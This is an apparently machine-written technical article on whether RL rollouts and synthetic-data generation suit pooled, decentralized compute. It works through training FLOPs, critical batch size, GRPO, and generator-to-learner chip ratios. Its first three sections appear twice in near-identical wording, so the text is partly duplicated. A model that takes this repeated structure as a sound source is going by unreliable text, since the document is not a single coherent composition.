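# Reinforcement learning rollouts and synthetic data as uses for pooled computing power

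## What are rollouts and synthetic data, and what caps the size of one training run?

Training a large language model means setting its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that its behaviour depends on. Developers usually train a model in one place, on chips joined by fast cables, because the chips have to exchange data throughout. In reinforcement learning, a part of modern training, the model makes many attempts at a task, and a program or another model scores them. A rollout is one complete attempt, including the model's reasoning and any use of tools. Synthetic data is training text that a model has written, rewritten or selected. Reinforcement learning and the production of synthetic data both consist largely of generating text, which separate machines can do while exchanging little data.

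That makes them candidates for pooled computing, in which chips in several places or under several owners work on one model without a fast network between them. One company may own the whole pool. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, sketches a single 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. The chips may instead connect over the ordinary internet, which is the subject of Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

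### The cost of a token

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, a model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights. This is the forward pass. Every weight in use contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N active parameters spends about 2N operations on each token it generates. (A parameter is a weight; the active ones are those that the model uses for a given token. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, leave most of their weights idle at any moment.)

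Training adds a backward pass. The computer compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, then works back through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The result is the gradient, a list with one number per weight. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, which triples the total work (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024, *Data movement limits to frontier model training*). Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or about 6 × N × D for a whole run, where D is the number of training tokens. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, from the Kempner Institute, uses the same formula, written as C ≈ 6ND. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 2 trillion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Generating 2 trillion tokens with the same model would take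 a third as many.

The count is approximate because it leaves out the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. The computation for this step grows with the length of the text. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph can neglect it for ordinary training documents, but a rollout of tens of thousands of tokens will take noticeably more than 2N operations per token.

### Larger batches

A rule called the optimizer turns the gradient into a small change to every weight, called an update. The gradient from a single text is a poor guide to what would help on text in general, so the chips average it over many texts. The text used for one update is called the batch. In data parallelism, the simplest way to divide the work, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process their own slice of the batch. The groups must add their gradients together before updating the weights.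 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that each copy receives about two numbers per weight at every update.

Someone with more chips can either enlarge the batch, so that each update uses more text, or split the same batch into smaller pieces, so that each update finishes sooner. Both approaches eventually stop helping as more chips are added.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explained why larger batches stop helping. The noise in the averaged gradient (its variance, to be exact) shrinks in proportion to the batch size. While the noise is large, doubling the batch makes each update nearly twice as useful. When the average already points almost exactly where the true gradient points, doubling the batch buys almost nothing. The turning point is the critical batch size, Bcrit. Rearranged, their equations give the number of updates K that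 a run needs to reach a fixed level of performance with batch size B:

K(B) = Kmin × (1 + Bcrit / B)

Kmin is the number of updates that would remain even with an infinitely large batch. The text processed along the way is B × K, or Kmin × (B + Bcrit). Suppose that Bcrit is 16 million tokens and Kmin is 50,000:

| Batch size (tokens) | Updates needed | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 250,000 | 1.0 trillion |
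| 16 million (critical) | 100,000 | 1.6 trillion |
| 160 million | 55,000 | 8.8 trillion |

Assume that the number of chips grows with the batch, so each update always takes the same time. Raising the batch from 4 million to 16 million tokens then requires four times as many chips and finishes the run in two fifths of the time. Raising it from 16 million to 160 million requires ten times as many chips and five and a half times as much text, but shortens the run by only 45 percent. The run needs at least 50,000 updates however many chips it uses, and these must happen one after another because each starts from the weights the previous one produced.

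McCandlish and his colleagues estimated the critical batch size from the gradient noise. Across eight tasks, their estimate predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude. The critical batch size ranged from tens of thousands of images for image recognition to millions of time steps for an agent that played the video game Dota 2. It also rose during training, because identifying a better model's remaining errors takes more data.

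For language models, the noise estimate now looks unreliable. It assumes a simpler optimizer than the ones developers use, and an error surface that curves equally in every direction. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly. They took saved checkpoints of two open models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, trained each for another 2 billion tokens at a range of batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch whose loss (the prediction error) stayed within 0.01 of the loss for smaller batches. This critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose fast, and levelled off around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The noise estimate was several orders of magnitude too low. Their threshold, the point where a larger batch begins to visibly raise the loss, differs slightly from the formula's,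 which is the point where a run needs twice the minimum text. The curves for the two models were similar, which fits earlier findings that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data and little on model size.

A law fitted in 2024 estimates the critical batch, in tokens, as a constant times D^0.47. The constant is 17.75 in Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* and 22.91 in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). A run on 10 trillion tokens would therefore have a critical batch of 23 or 30 million tokens. I would not rely on either figure, but the exponent matters more than the constant.

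## What are rollouts and synthetic data, and what caps the size of one training run?

Training a large language model means setting its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that its behaviour depends on. Developers usually do this in one place, on chips that fast cables join into almost a single machine, because the chips have to exchange data throughout. Two parts of modern training need less of this exchange. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and a program or another model scores them. A rollout is one complete attempt, including the model's reasoning and any use of tools. Synthetic data is training text that a model has written, rewritten or selected. Producing rollouts and synthetic data consists largely of generating text with a model, and machines generating separate texts need to exchange little data.

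That makes rollouts and synthetic data candidates for pooled computing, in which chips in several places, or under several owners, work on one model without a fast network between them. Such a pool may belong to one company. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, sketches a single 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* A pool may also connect its chips over the ordinary internet, which is the subject of Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

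### The cost of a token

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, a model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights. This is the forward pass. Every weight in use contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N active parameters spends about 2N operations on each token it generates. (A parameter is a weight; the active ones are those that the model uses for a given token. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, leave most of their weights idle at any moment.)

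Training adds a backward pass. The computer compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, then works back through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The resulting list, one number per weight, is the gradient. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, which triples the total work (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024, *Data movement limits to frontier model training*). Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, and a whole run takes about 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens. The Kempner Institute's *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* gives the same formula, C ≈ 6ND. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 2 trillion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Generating 2 trillion tokens with the same model would take a third of that.

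The count is approximate because it leaves out the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph can neglect this step for ordinary training documents, but a rollout of tens of thousands of tokens may take noticeably more than 2N operations per token.

### Larger batches

A rule called the optimizer turns the gradient into a small change to the weights, called an update. The gradient from a single text is a poor guide to what would help on text in general, so the chips average gradients over many texts. The text used for one update is called the batch. The simplest way to share this work is data parallelism, in which several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process their own slice of the batch. The groups have to add their gradients together before each update. By Erdil and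 Schneider-Joseph's count, each copy receives about two numbers per weight at every update.

Someone with more chips can use them in two ways, both of which stop helping beyond some point. They can enlarge the batch, so that each update uses more text, or split the same batch into smaller pieces, so that each update finishes sooner.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explained why larger batches stop helping. The noise in the averaged gradient (its variance, to be exact) shrinks in proportion to the batch size. While the noise is large, doubling the batch makes each update nearly twice as useful. When the average already points almost exactly where the true gradient points, doubling the batch buys almost nothing. The turning point is the critical batch size, Bcrit. Rearranged, their equations give the number of updates K that a run needs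 to reach a fixed level of performance with batch size B:

K(B) = Kmin × (1 + Bcrit / B)

Kmin is the number of updates that would remain even with an infinitely large batch. The text processed along the way is B × K, or Kmin × (B + Bcrit). Suppose that Bcrit is 16 million tokens and Kmin is 50,000:

| Batch size (tokens) | Updates needed | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 250,000 | 1.0 trillion |
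| 16 million (critical) | 100,000 | 1.6 trillion |
| 160 million | 55,000 | 8.8 trillion |

If the number of chips grows in proportion to the batch, every update takes the same time. Raising the batch from 4 million to 16 million tokens then takes four times as many chips and cuts the run to two fifths of its original time. Raising it from 16 million to 160 million takes ten times as many chips but makes the run only 45 percent shorter than it was at 16 million, and the run processes five and a half times as much text. Even with more chips, the run needs at least 50,000 updates, which must happen one after another because each starts from the weights the previous one produced.

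McCandlish and colleagues estimated the critical batch size from the gradient noise and found that the estimate predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude across eight tasks. The critical batch size was tens of thousands of images for image recognition and millions of time steps for an agent that played the video game Dota 2. It also rose during training, as the models' errors shrank.

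For language models, the noise estimate now looks unreliable. It assumes a simpler optimizer than developers use and an error surface that curves equally in every direction. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly. They trained saved checkpoints of two open models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, for another 2 billion tokens each at a range of batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch whose loss (the prediction error) stayed within 0.01 of the smaller ones. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose fast, and levelled off around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens (about 17 million tokens). The noise estimate was several orders of magnitude too low. Their threshold is the point beyond which a larger batch visibly worsens the loss, which differs slightly from the formula's threshold, the point where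 a run needs twice the minimum text.

The 1B and 7B curves looked much alike, which fits earlier findings that the critical batch depends mainly on the amount of training data and little on the size of the model. A law fitted in 2024 sets the critical batch at a constant times D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. The constant is 17.75 in Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* and 22.91 in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), so a run on 10 trillion tokens would have a critical batch of 23 million tokens with the first constant or 30 million with the second. The exponent matters more than this discrepancy, because with a hundred times the data, the critical batch grows only about ninefold and the number of successive updates grows more than elevenfold.

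Better methods can move the limit. Merrill and colleagues started training OLMo 1B with small batches and doubled the batch size as the critical batch grew, reaching a slightly better loss with 43 percent fewer updates. The choice of optimizer also matters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports experiments in which Muon, a newer optimizer, reached a lower loss using large batches for most of the run than the widely used AdamW did with smaller batches.

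### Faster updates

Data movement limits how finely a batch can be divided. Besides copying the model, chips can divide its layers among themselves, or divide each matrix multiplication, which requires them to combine results after every one or two multiplications. The finer the pieces, the less arithmetic a chip does for each number it fetches from memory or other chips, until it spends most of its time waiting. Even within one cluster, links are slower over longer distances. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) gives 900 gigabytes per second for each Nvidia H100 chip within a machine of eight, and 100 gigabytes per second between machines.

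Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated the best arrangement of chips for training runs of every size. With H100s and a three-month limit, runs larger than about 2 × 10²⁸ operations push chips below 80 percent of the speed that a single chip can sustain. The simulation assumes 20 training tokens per parameter and a critical batch size that grows only with the sixth root of the run's total operations. It also assumes that chips never fail, which makes the result optimistic.

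Latency, the minimum delay before any result arrives, however small the piece of work, sets a harder limit of about 2 × 10³¹ operations. Epoch AI calculates this limit assuming a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds per matrix multiplication. One update needs at least four multiplications per layer in sequence, two forward and two back, so it takes at least about 4 milliseconds. A little under 2 billion such updates fit in three months. At 4 million tokens each, that is enough text for a model of about 400 trillion parameters, which takes about 2 × 10³¹ operations to train. A developer with enough money can push past slow bandwidth, which only wastes chips, but adding chips doesn't reduce latency.

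Both figures depend heavily on the batch size. When Epoch AI put the D^0.47 law into the same model, the point where efficiency drops moved from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰. An even steeper law, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, moved it to 3 × 10³³, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call rather optimistic. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumes a nine-month training run and batches of 60 million tokens, and puts the latency limit between 2 × 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³². Erdil and Besiroglu released a simulator in November 2024 that runs the original model and lets users vary the assumptions, but they did not publish a new ceiling with it.

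Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The 2 × 10²⁸ mark is two hundred times that threshold. If training runs keep growing four- or fivefold a year, as they did from 2010 to 2024, they would reach 2 × 10²⁸ in three to four years, around 2028. But these ceilings are for purpose-built clusters. Chips training a shared model the same way over slow links would lose efficiency in far smaller training runs.

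### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes what the chips are used for. The model being trained, called the policy, attempts a task, and a grader checks its answer. Suppose the task is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The policy has to work out the answer unaided, and the grader, a few lines of code, compares its final number with the correct one, 467. For programming tasks, the grader may be a set of tests that the code must pass; for essays, it may be another model with a marking scheme.

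DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. One step goes as follows.

1. The policy receives the prompt and writes a group of rollouts, say eight. Chance enters into the choice of each token, so the eight differ.
2. The grader scores them. Two reach 467 and get 1. Six get 0, perhaps because they counted the multiples of 15 twice and arrived at 533.
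3. Each score becomes an advantage, the score minus the group's average. The average is 0.25, so the correct rollouts have an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. (The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives about +1.7 and −0.6.)
4. The learner, the tightly connected group of chips that computes gradients, changes the weights so that the tokens of the correct rollouts become more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely.

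Each update draws on groups from many prompts, and the updated policy then generates the next groups. If all eight rollouts in a group succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Tasks therefore have to be hard for the current policy but not impossible. Patel and AJ (2025) report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that one stage of training Alibaba's Qwen model used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers, strictly selected for difficulty and breadth. They also note that a group can range from a few rollouts to hundreds, and conclude that reinforcement learning requires a lot of generation.

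If the learner uses every rollout once, generation accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic, because generating a token takes 2N operations and learning from it takes 6N. This holds for any group size. Generation needs more computing power than training when developers discard most of the rollouts, or when the machines that generate them run well below full speed. In general, if a share f of the generated tokens goes into training, generation takes 1/(3f) times as many operations as training. That ratio is one third if developers keep every token, one if they keep a third of them, and ten if they keep one in thirty.

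### Text written for training

Synthetic data follows the same arithmetic. For example, a model can turn a rambling forum post about why bread dough collapses into a clear question with a step-by-step answer, keeping the facts and dropping the digressions. The new version is added to the training text or replaces the original. Nobody has checked it, so it is only as good as the post and the model that rewrote it.

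The counting problem can be used to make verified synthetic data. A model writes thirty solutions, and a program discards every one that does not end in 467. Generating and checking the solutions is the same work as in GRPO, but here the remaining solutions are saved to a file and can be used for training next month, or to train a different model. GRPO needs attempts, including failures, from the current policy or one close to it, and it needs new ones after every update. Because the program checks only the final number, the saved solutions may include some that reach 467 by faulty reasoning.

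Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that generating a new training set would take roughly as much computing as training the new model on it, doubling the total. But for AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing program, DeepMind used about a hundred times more computing on simulated games than on training the underlying model. The rules of Go determine who has won, so the result of each game can be checked without error. Where checking is imperfect, Epoch AI warned, data quality may stop improving even as a model generates more, and a model trained too heavily on machine-written text may get worse.

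If generation can make up most of the work, can scattered chips do it while the updates stay in one place, and does the model improve as a result?

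## Why can text generation be spread over distant machines when a model update cannot?

Whether a job can run outside the data centre depends mostly on how much computing it involves for each byte it transfers. A machine on a slow connection is still useful if it works for several minutes and then sends a small file, as it does when generating rollouts. Computing a share of a model update, however, ends with an exchange of data larger than the model itself.

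### Operations per byte

If the policy is a dense model, meaning that every parameter is active for every token, and has 32 billion parameters, generating a rollout of 10,000 tokens takes 6.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, at two operations per parameter per token. The generator, which is the machine or group of machines that runs the policy, then sends the learner the tokens and the probability the policy assigned to each. The learner uses these probabilities to correct for differences between the policy that produced the rollout and the policy it is now training. At four bytes per token and four per probability, the rollout is 80 kilobytes.

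Now suppose one group of chips in a data-parallel run of the same model processes 1 million tokens for each update. At six operations per parameter per token, it performs 1.9 × 10¹⁷ operations. It then receives about two numbers per parameter from the other groups, or 128 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

| | One rollout | One group's share of an update |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10,000 | 1 million |
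| Operations | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Data exchanged | 80 kilobytes | 128 gigabytes |
| Operations per byte | 8 billion | 1.5 million |
| Transfer time at 1 gigabit per second | under 1 millisecond | 17 minutes |

The generator does about 5,300 times as much computation per byte. If the group is a machine with eight chips that together sustain 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, it processes its million tokens in one minute and then spends 17 minutes receiving gradients.

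Rollout length does not affect this comparison. For a model with N parameters, the generator performs 2N operations and sends 8 bytes per token, which is N/4 operations per byte. A group that processes T tokens per update performs 6NT operations and receives 4N bytes, which is 1.5T operations per byte. A larger model therefore improves only the generator's ratio. The group can improve its ratio by processing more tokens per update, but the critical batch size limits how many tokens all the groups together can usefully process. Sixteen groups with a million tokens each already fill a batch of 16 million. If 160 groups shared that batch, each would perform only 150,000 operations per byte.

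These figures ignore the prompt, which is usually small, and the work of relating each token to earlier ones. They assume that the groups exchange uncompressed 16-bit gradients at every update and that the learner needs only one probability per token. If it needed the probability of every token the policy could have chosen, perhaps 150,000 at each position, the same rollout would fill 3 gigabytes at two bytes per probability. The biggest omission is the new weights that each generator needs from time to time. A generator that downloaded a full 64-gigabyte copy after every million tokens would do a million operations per byte, fewer than the data-parallel group.

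Even then, the generator would have an advantage in timing, because it can keep writing with the old weights while the new ones arrive. No group can begin the next update until the gradients have arrived. Failures also do less damage to generation. If a generator crashes, its unfinished rollouts are lost, but the other generators carry on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls fault tolerance trivial on the generating side, because generators hold no lasting state. A group that drops out mid-update takes part of the batch with it, and the others must wait or continue without that part.

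### Inside one generator

Rollouts are independent, so extra machines can generate more of them at once. Extra machines do not make any single rollout finish sooner, because the policy must choose each token before it can choose the next. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes a run with a limit of 128,000 tokens per rollout in which one straggler took 7,500 seconds, more than two hours.

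Decoding, or producing tokens one at a time, also makes poor use of a chip's arithmetic capacity. For each token, the chip must read every active weight from its memory, and it uses each weight for only two operations. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, reads it at about 3.35 terabytes per second, and can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Reading the 64 gigabytes of weights in the example takes 19 milliseconds, so a single rollout produces about 52 tokens per second and takes a little over three minutes to reach 10,000. In each 19-millisecond step, the chip could perform 1.9 × 10¹³ operations, but producing one token takes only 6.4 × 10¹⁰, a third of one percent.

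Decoding many rollouts at once solves this, because the chip reads the weights once and applies them to every rollout in the batch. This batch is the set of rollouts a generator is writing at the same time, and is separate from the batch used for an update. Going by the H100's figures, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights at about 300 simultaneous rollouts.

Memory usually runs out first. The chip stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache, or KV cache, so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Each rollout has its own cache. If the model has 64 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer, a common design at this size, the cache takes 262 kilobytes per token, or 2.6 gigabytes for a rollout of 10,000 tokens. One H100 has room for six such caches alongside the weights.

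Eight H100s that share one copy of the weights have room for 200 rollouts. At every step they have to read the weights and all 200 caches, 588 gigabytes in total. This takes 22 milliseconds at their combined speed, so the machine produces about 9,100 tokens per second and uses about 7 percent of its arithmetic capacity. More rollouts would hardly help, because each one adds another cache to read. At this length of text, reading the caches alone would limit the machine to about 10,200 tokens per second. Shorter texts have smaller caches and so allow a higher rate.

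Generation therefore takes a larger share of chip time than of arithmetic. If the learner runs at 40 percent of its chips' peak speed and the generator at 7 percent, generating a token takes a third as many operations as learning from it but nearly twice as much chip time.

Chen and colleagues measured something similar when they trained a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, on programming tasks. They assigned 64 Nvidia H200 chips to learning and 192 to generation. The system started more rollouts than it needed and discarded 60 percent of them, mostly to avoid waiting for the slowest. If the discarded rollouts were about as long as the others, generation required about 80 percent as much arithmetic as learning. Yet even with three times as many chips for generation, the learner spent 30 percent of its time waiting for rollouts. The learner was also inefficient,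 running at 10.5 percent of its chips' peak speed.

Reading caches and weights also forces a choice between the speed of each rollout and total output. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) explains that a larger batch produces more tokens each time the weights are read, but leaves less memory bandwidth for each rollout, so each one takes longer. *CTRL* (2026) notes that the batch shrinks as rollouts finish, so the last and longest ones may occupy a machine that is mostly idle.

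### A whole copy for every generator

Each generator needs all of the policy's weights. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory cannot hold the 32-billion-parameter model even at one byte per weight. Larger models need several chips for each copy, and those chips exchange data for every token.

If the chips sharing a copy were in different cities and split every layer of the 64-layer model among themselves, combining their results twice per layer, each token would require 128 exchanges. With a delay of 50 milliseconds per exchange, each token would take 6.4 seconds and the 10,000-token rollout almost 18 hours. Giving each machine a block of complete layers requires far fewer exchanges. With four machines, the data makes four trips per token, which add 0.2 seconds, and the rollout takes a little over half an hour. The machines could work on other rollouts while they wait, but every additional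 rollout needs memory for its cache.

A rollout pool therefore consists of separate generators, with fast links inside each one and slow links between them. In Chen and colleagues' test with the Qwen model, the 192 generating chips formed 24 generators of eight chips each. For GLM-5, a larger model, they used two generators of 64 chips each. Only operators with a substantial cluster at each site could contribute generators that large.

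Engineers may also divide a model among several chips when it would fit on one. *OrchestrRL* (2026) reports tests with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which needs only 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, on five generators of eight Nvidia H800 chips each. Eight chips can read the weights almost eight times as fast as one, so each rollout advances faster, as long as the links between the chips are fast enough. Generation used 40 of the 72 chips, and learning used the other 32.

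### Chips for generating and chips for learning

Memory size and speed usually matter more for a generator than arithmetic speed. A learner processes all the tokens of a finished rollout together, so it can reuse each weight thousands of times per read and benefits from fast arithmetic. It also needs fast links for combining gradients. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues that one cluster doing both jobs wastes arithmetic while generating and memory speed while learning. It recommends separate clusters, with 8-bit numbers for generation and 16-bit numbers for training. Using 8 bits instead of 16 halves both the weight data a generator reads and the memory the model takes up, which leaves more room for caches.

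This suggests that a pool could assign generation to cheaper chips with good memory and modest arithmetic. *RollArt* (2025) tested the idea with two Nvidia chips, the H800, which has fast arithmetic, and the H20, which has fast memory. The learner always had 32 H800s. For generation, it compared three sets of chips of about equal cost: 72 H800s, 208 H20s, and a mixture of 64 H800s and 24 H20s. The set of H20s did worst, although it had nearly three times as many chips as the set of H800s.

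A model that uses tools keeps receiving new text, such as the contents of a file or the output of a program, and has to process it before writing anything further. This step, called prefill, handles many tokens together, so it depends on fast arithmetic, as learning does. The mixed set of chips worked better because the system sent mathematical problems and games, which consist mostly of decoding, to the H20s and kept the tasks with a lot of prefill on the H800s. A pool of chips with fast memory and slow arithmetic therefore suits long mathematical reasoning but is a poor match for programming agents that read large amounts of code.

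*CTRL* responds to the same mismatch differently, by running generation and learning on the same chips at the same time so that the learner can use the arithmetic capacity that decoding leaves idle. The two jobs still compete for memory, and the operator has to set how much of each chip the learner may use. This is a serious alternative to separation within a single cluster, but it does little for chips scattered across the internet, because each chip that took on part of the learning would also have to exchange gradients.

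### Game-playing programs

Researchers separated generation from learning years before anyone trained language models to reason in this way. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPU chips playing the games while 64 second-generation TPUs trained the network (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). In chess, the system played 44 million games and updated the network 700,000 times in nine hours. It then won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, a leading chess program.

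AlphaZero used 78 generating chips for every learning chip because of how it chose its moves. Before each move it ran 800 simulations, most of which required the network to evaluate a position. Producing one position for the learner therefore took several hundred forward passes, while learning from it once took about as much arithmetic as three forward passes. The ratio is a poor guide to what reasoning models need, because they have no such search built in and because AlphaZero's two kinds of TPU differed in speed.

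In the widely used A3C method, workers played the game, computed gradients and sent them to a central server. In IMPALA, another DeepMind system, workers instead sent records of their play, and the learner computed all the gradients (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018). With 500 processor cores playing and one graphics chip learning, IMPALA handled 250,000 frames per second, while A3C reached at most 50,000 with 200 cores. Play could spread over loosely connected machines, but when Espeholt and colleagues used several learners, they kept them synchronised because they considered this vital for learning efficiently from the data.

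OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019, was trained on three groups of machines. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 80,000 to 172,800 processor cores ran the game, 500 to 1,440 graphics chips chose the moves, and 480 to 1,536 computed updates. Each group accounted for about 30 percent of the cost, and overheads made up the rest. The chips computing updates averaged their gradients at every update, while the machines running the game sent in a stretch of play about once a minute.

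Dota 2 was much less suited to slow links than text is. The policy had about 159 million parameters, so each decision took roughly 3 × 10⁸ operations, but each decision also used some 16,000 numbers describing the state of the game. Sending those numbers to the learner at four bytes each works out to about 5,000 operations per byte, less than a millionth of the figure for the 32-billion-parameter language model. OpenAI ran the whole system, called OpenAI Five, in Google's cloud. Nous Research's *Introducing Atropos* names OpenAI Five as a precedent for the company's own software, which coordinates language models as they write rollouts on potentially thousands of machines.

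Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that began in January 2018, moved self-play from the data centre to volunteers' computers. Each volunteer runs a program that downloads the latest network, plays games against itself and uploads the results. A central server collects the games and passes them to the machines that train the network. By June 2025 volunteers had contributed over 2.5 billion games, more than fifty times as many as AlphaZero played in its chess run. They were adding about a million a day, and at that rate they would take six weeks to match AlphaZero's nine hours of play. Leela reached grandmaster level within months and won the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019, beating Stockfish in the final. More recently its developers have trained most of its networks on stored games from earlier runs, which makes those games synthetic data. Volunteers can generate the games because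 the network is small enough to run on a single volunteer's computer.

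## How much computing can rollouts absorb, and what runs short first?

The number of generators that one learner can keep busy depends mainly on how many rollouts developers generate for each one they train on. In the runs with published figures, 1 to 3.5 chips generate text for every chip that trains the model, and the learner still spends much of its time waiting. More generators would help as long as there are enough suitable tasks, sandboxes to run them in, and graders that can tell good answers from bad ones. Suitable tasks with reliable graders are the most likely to run short, because somebody has to build and check every task, while an operator can rent more chips and sandboxes.

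### Generating versus learning

If a system generates k rollouts for each one it uses, and the unused rollouts are the same length as the used ones, generation takes k/3 times as many operations as learning.

Chip-hours also depend on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that each job achieves:

generating chip-hours ÷ learning chip-hours = (k / 3) × (learner's utilisation ÷ generator's utilisation)

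With the earlier example's figures of 40 percent and 7 percent, the ratio is about 1.9 times k. A learner running on 1,000 chips would keep about 1,900 chips of the same kind busy generating rollouts if it used every rollout, and about 7,600 if it used one in four.

When the same chips alternate between the two jobs, a ratio of 1.9 means that generation takes 66 percent of the time. Several published shares are higher. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA paper on sending new weights to generators, puts generation at over 70 percent of wall-clock time, though as background rather than its own measurement. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier figures of roughly 70, 85 and over 90 percent, the highest for tasks with long outputs. In that paper's own tests, generation took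 49 percent of the time with ordinary responses and 58 percent with long reasoning. By the formula, 85 percent corresponds to a k of 3 and 90 percent to a k of nearly 5. But time spent waiting for the slowest rollout also counts as generation, so a high share does not prove that developers discarded many rollouts.

Runs that assign separate chips to the two jobs are easier to interpret. *Olmo 3* (2025) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) report the split for open models, and Chen and colleagues report it for their own experiments.

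| Run | Generating | Learning | Ratio | Time the learner waited | Ratio per hour of actual learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, 32 billion parameters | 20 machines | 8 machines | 2.5 | 75% | 10 |
| *Olmo 3*, 7 billion parameters | 7 machines | 2 machines | 3.5 | similar | 14 |
| *Instella-MoE Technical Report* | 16 chips | 8 chips | 2 | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen | 192 chips | 64 chips | 3 | 30% | 4.3 |
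| Chen and colleagues, GLM-5 | 128 chips | 128 chips | 1 | 74% | 3.8 |

The last column divides the ratio by the share of time the learner was working. *Olmo 3* reports about 14 for the smaller model, which matches this calculation, but only about 5 for the larger one, where the calculation gives 10. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into these models, found that generation accounted for most of the time and energy used in their reinforcement learning.

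Tool use can make updates take longer than generating rollouts. In the experiments in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), updates took most of the running time even with only four rollouts per prompt. A likely reason is that a model using tools writes short commands and receives long results, so the learner processes many tokens that the generator didn't have to decode one at a time.

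The largest run with a published cost breakdown falls in between. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model with 1.02 trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active, that the company trained on programming and other tool-using tasks for $2.6 million. Generation made up 43.8 percent of the cost, learning 43.5 percent and grading 12.7 percent. If the chips were comparable, the one-to-one ratio of generation to learning means the generators reached at least a third of the learner's utilisation, about twice the proportion in the example. Xiaomi kept the generators' memory full of unfinished rollouts, stored most of the weights as 4-bit numbers, and used a small draft model to propose several tokens at a time for the large one to check.

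### Groups that teach nothing

If the policy solves a task with probability p and makes G independent attempts, the probability that all of them pass or all fail, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from, is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% | 60% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% | under 0.1% |
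| 20% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

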